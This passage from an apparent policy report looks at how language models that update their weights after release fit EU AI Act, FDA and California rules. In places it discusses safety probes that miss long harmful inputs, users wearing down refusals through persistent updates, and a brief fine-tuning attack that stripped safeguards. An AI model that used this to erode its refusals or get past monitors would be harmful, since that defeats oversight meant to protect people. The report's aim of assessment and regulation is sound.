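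*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of long harmful inputs, because a short harmful passage hardly affects the average. The best new design, which uses the highest score from any short window, missed 3%.

The objection is right about temporary updates, because a fast-weight memory that resets after each conversation only adds to a problem testers already have. It is much weaker for persistent updates, which remain after the context is gone and affect unrelated conversations.

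Testers can measure how much the updates add to any weakening of refusals by running the same series of conversations through two copies of the system, one with updates on and one with them off. This works for methods that can run without updates, such as In-Place TTT and per-request fine-tuning. If refusals weaken equally in both copies, the context is responsible and existing tests need improving. If they weaken only in the copy with updates on, the operator has a reason to reset the weights more often or change the update rule.

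## Legal rules for models that change after release

Most AI rules attach duties to a product when a company first sells it or puts it to use. Because software changes, many also include a test for whether a changed product counts as a new one. The European Union's AI Act has two such tests, one for systems with high-risk uses and one for general-purpose models.

### High-risk systems in the EU

High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants and AI in many medical devices. Before selling one, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan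 in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

A system that keeps learning can change a great deal without legally counting as a new one. Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, changes aren't a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes in advance too. A provider can't list future weights ahead of time but can describe the update rule, the data it will use and how much the system's performance may change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, concludes that learning from users can qualify as a predetermined change if it stays within the limits set in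 the risk assessment.

It is unclear how broad such a plan can be. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department retrains its screening tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The task and the kind of data are the same, but the shift might still affect compliance. CERRE notes that a broad initial assessment can spare a provider later ones, which gives providers a reason to write vague plans. A regulator could enforce a plan to keep refusals above 98% on a fixed test, but a plan to "learn from user feedback" would rule out almost nothing. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on this.

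Article 15(4) also requires providers to design learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any feedback loops that remain. For example, a hiring tool might learn from which applicants get interviews. If it ranks one group low, recruiters meet few people from that group, and the next update contains few examples of successful applicants from it. The duty doesn't clearly cover a chatbot whose refusals weaken because users reward compliance. Article 15's general requirement that systems stay robust throughout their lifecycle fits that case better.

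Test-time training also blurs the Act's distinction between training data, which is used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data, which the system uses to produce an output. A prompt that a model trains on is both. Providers can check the quality of a training set before release, as the Act requires for high-risk systems, but they can't check prompts that will be written afterwards.

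### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the exception for planned changes as it was.

Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only after "significant changes in their designs", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This test is hard to apply to a learning system released in 2027, whose weights might change daily while its architecture and update rule stay the same. Such a system would also have no initial conformity assessment showing which changes the provider had planned.

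Since December 2, 2026, a new provision of the Act has banned the sale of systems that foreseeably generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists refusal training as a possible safeguard and requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse. A provider would find it hard to defend an image model whose users could weaken its refusals through updates, whether or not the updates counted as modifications.

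The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the July regulation did not defer them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

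### The one-third threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that updates its model every hour therefore never creates a legally new model, but it must keep its documentation up to date. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously.

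A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

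They approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Since P stays the same, a company reaches the threshold by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion tokens.

One update on a 100,000-token prompt is a fifty-millionth of this. If the operator resets the weights afterwards, no version of the model comes near the threshold.

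Small updates to one shared set of weights can add up to 5 trillion training tokens in less than two weeks if a service trains on 1,000 tokens from each of 400 million daily requests, the number Cursor reported for Tab. The guidelines don't appear to include a rule for adding up a modifier's successive changes. Adding them up makes sense for shared weights, because the final weights reflect all of the changes, but it makes little sense across separate adapters. If a million users each supply 5 million tokens to their own adapter, the total is also 5 trillion, but no adapter has learned from more than 5 million.

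Providers must add up their own compute over a model's lifecycle, including compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and notify the Commission if the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A literal reading of this rule could include updates that a reset deletes. On that reading, the 8-billion-parameter model would pass the threshold after training on about 193 trillion tokens of prompts, without becoming more capable. The guidelines' general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which is a good reason to exclude discarded updates.

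Compute is also a poor measure of changes in safety. The ten-step attack on GPT-OSS-120B described earlier used far less compute than any of these thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* nevertheless presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. A report from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, explores measuring changes in behaviour directly, for instance by comparing a model's answers before and after a modification. Such a comparison could detect a small update that removed refusals, if the test included harmful requests.

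### Advance approval for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan instead. Once the FDA authorises the plan, manufacturers can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

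The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. **Description of modifications:** the specific changes planned, whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether they will be the same on every device.
2. **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release the update.
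3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and the combined effect of all of them.

The impact assessment deals with accumulation directly, which the EU's compute threshold does not.

No authorised medical device appears to retrain a neural network continuously while in use, but simpler kinds of adaptation have reached patients. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin-dosing system that the FDA cleared in 2023, keeps adjusting its doses to each user. Because it has one narrow task and adapts by a fixed method, its manufacturer can state fairly precisely what may change, which nobody can do for a general-purpose chatbot.

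If a developer retrains a language model every few hours, a plan could specify the update rule, a limit on total change and a refusal test that each new version must pass.

Approving changes to one device also doesn't protect the systems that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and two others use the scores to guide anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. An update within the first system's approved plan improves its accuracy for elderly patients but changes what a high score means. The other two systems may then perform worse, even though they haven't been changed.

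### California's law and company frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

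California's law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law itself doesn't define how much change is enough. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, builds on the California law.

The companies' frameworks have based the timing of new evaluations on both growth in compute and elapsed time. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, since revised, required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Time limits like these catch gradual change that no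 single update would reveal, but a shared model could change a lot in three months.

These triggers depend on capability, but a model can lose its refusals without becoming more capable. OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes closer to covering this, because it applies when OpenAI changes how it deploys a model, such as by allowing fine-tuning, and earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. Turning on persistent updates would be a natural example.

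### Can existing rules cope?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that models that keep learning after release would undermine several approaches to regulation. Compute thresholds would become less reliable as models gained new abilities. An audit before release would miss a dangerous skill that a model later learned in a university laboratory, or a user's later erosion of its safeguards. If each user's model developed separately, regulators would face at least as many models as users.

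He also worries about liability. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company adapts the model for insurance. An insurance agent's ordinary use then gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but did not intend it and may not know how to detect it, while the developer has the expertise but has lost some control over the model. Rules aimed at AI companies instead of individual models don't solve this problem, because important changes would still happen after the company's work was done.

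Wilf-Townsend uses "test-time training" as another name for continual learning, so most of his argument concerns updates that last. He accepts that the technology may turn out to be little more than a better memory. The remedies he considers include continuous monitoring of individual users' models, which would threaten privacy, and rules on how developers let models change.

EU law already includes part of the second remedy. The exception for planned changes requires the provider to set limits on learning before release, and under the lifecycle approach each user's version doesn't have to count as a new model. A developer that hosts the model also keeps more control than the insurance example suggests, because it chooses the update rule and can reset the weights. It loses that control when users run the model on their own computers.

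Existing rules can therefore probably assign responsibility for most hosted models, but it is less certain that regulators could tell whether a company was meeting its duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter warning that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. Those declarations would be harder to check if a model changed daily.

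### Two cases

Suppose a company runs a language model that updates its weights while handling requests. In one version the weights reset after each request, and in the other the company keeps an adapter for each user. The table assumes that all the rules above apply.

| Rule | Reset after each request | Adapter kept for each user |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk use | Probably no substantial modification if the assessed system already included the updates | Exempt only if the provider planned and assessed the learning, and it stays within the limits |
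| EU, general-purpose model run by its provider | Same model | Same model, with documentation and any risk assessment covering the adapters |
| EU, general-purpose model run by another company | Far below the one-third threshold | Far below it for each adapter |
| FDA, medical device | The FDA could review the update method as part of the device | Would probably need a plan for automatic changes that differ between users |
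| California | Unlikely to be a modified version | Depends on the developer's own criteria |

With resets, the main legal risk comes from turning updates on after the assessment. Doing so changes the system, and it could be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it and it affects robustness, even though each update lasts only seconds.

If a hiring tool keeps a separate adapter for each of 1,000 recruiters and one adapter drifts outside the assessed limits, the Act doesn't make clear whether the whole system has changed or only that recruiter's copy. The provider can avoid the problem by resetting any adapter that reaches a limit, as long as it checks them often enough.

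It is also unclear who would have modified the tool. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The recruiter's employer supplied the data, but the vendor wrote the update rule and stores the adapter. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a change. By the same reasoning, the vendor should remain responsible unless the employer downloaded the model and ran the updates itself.
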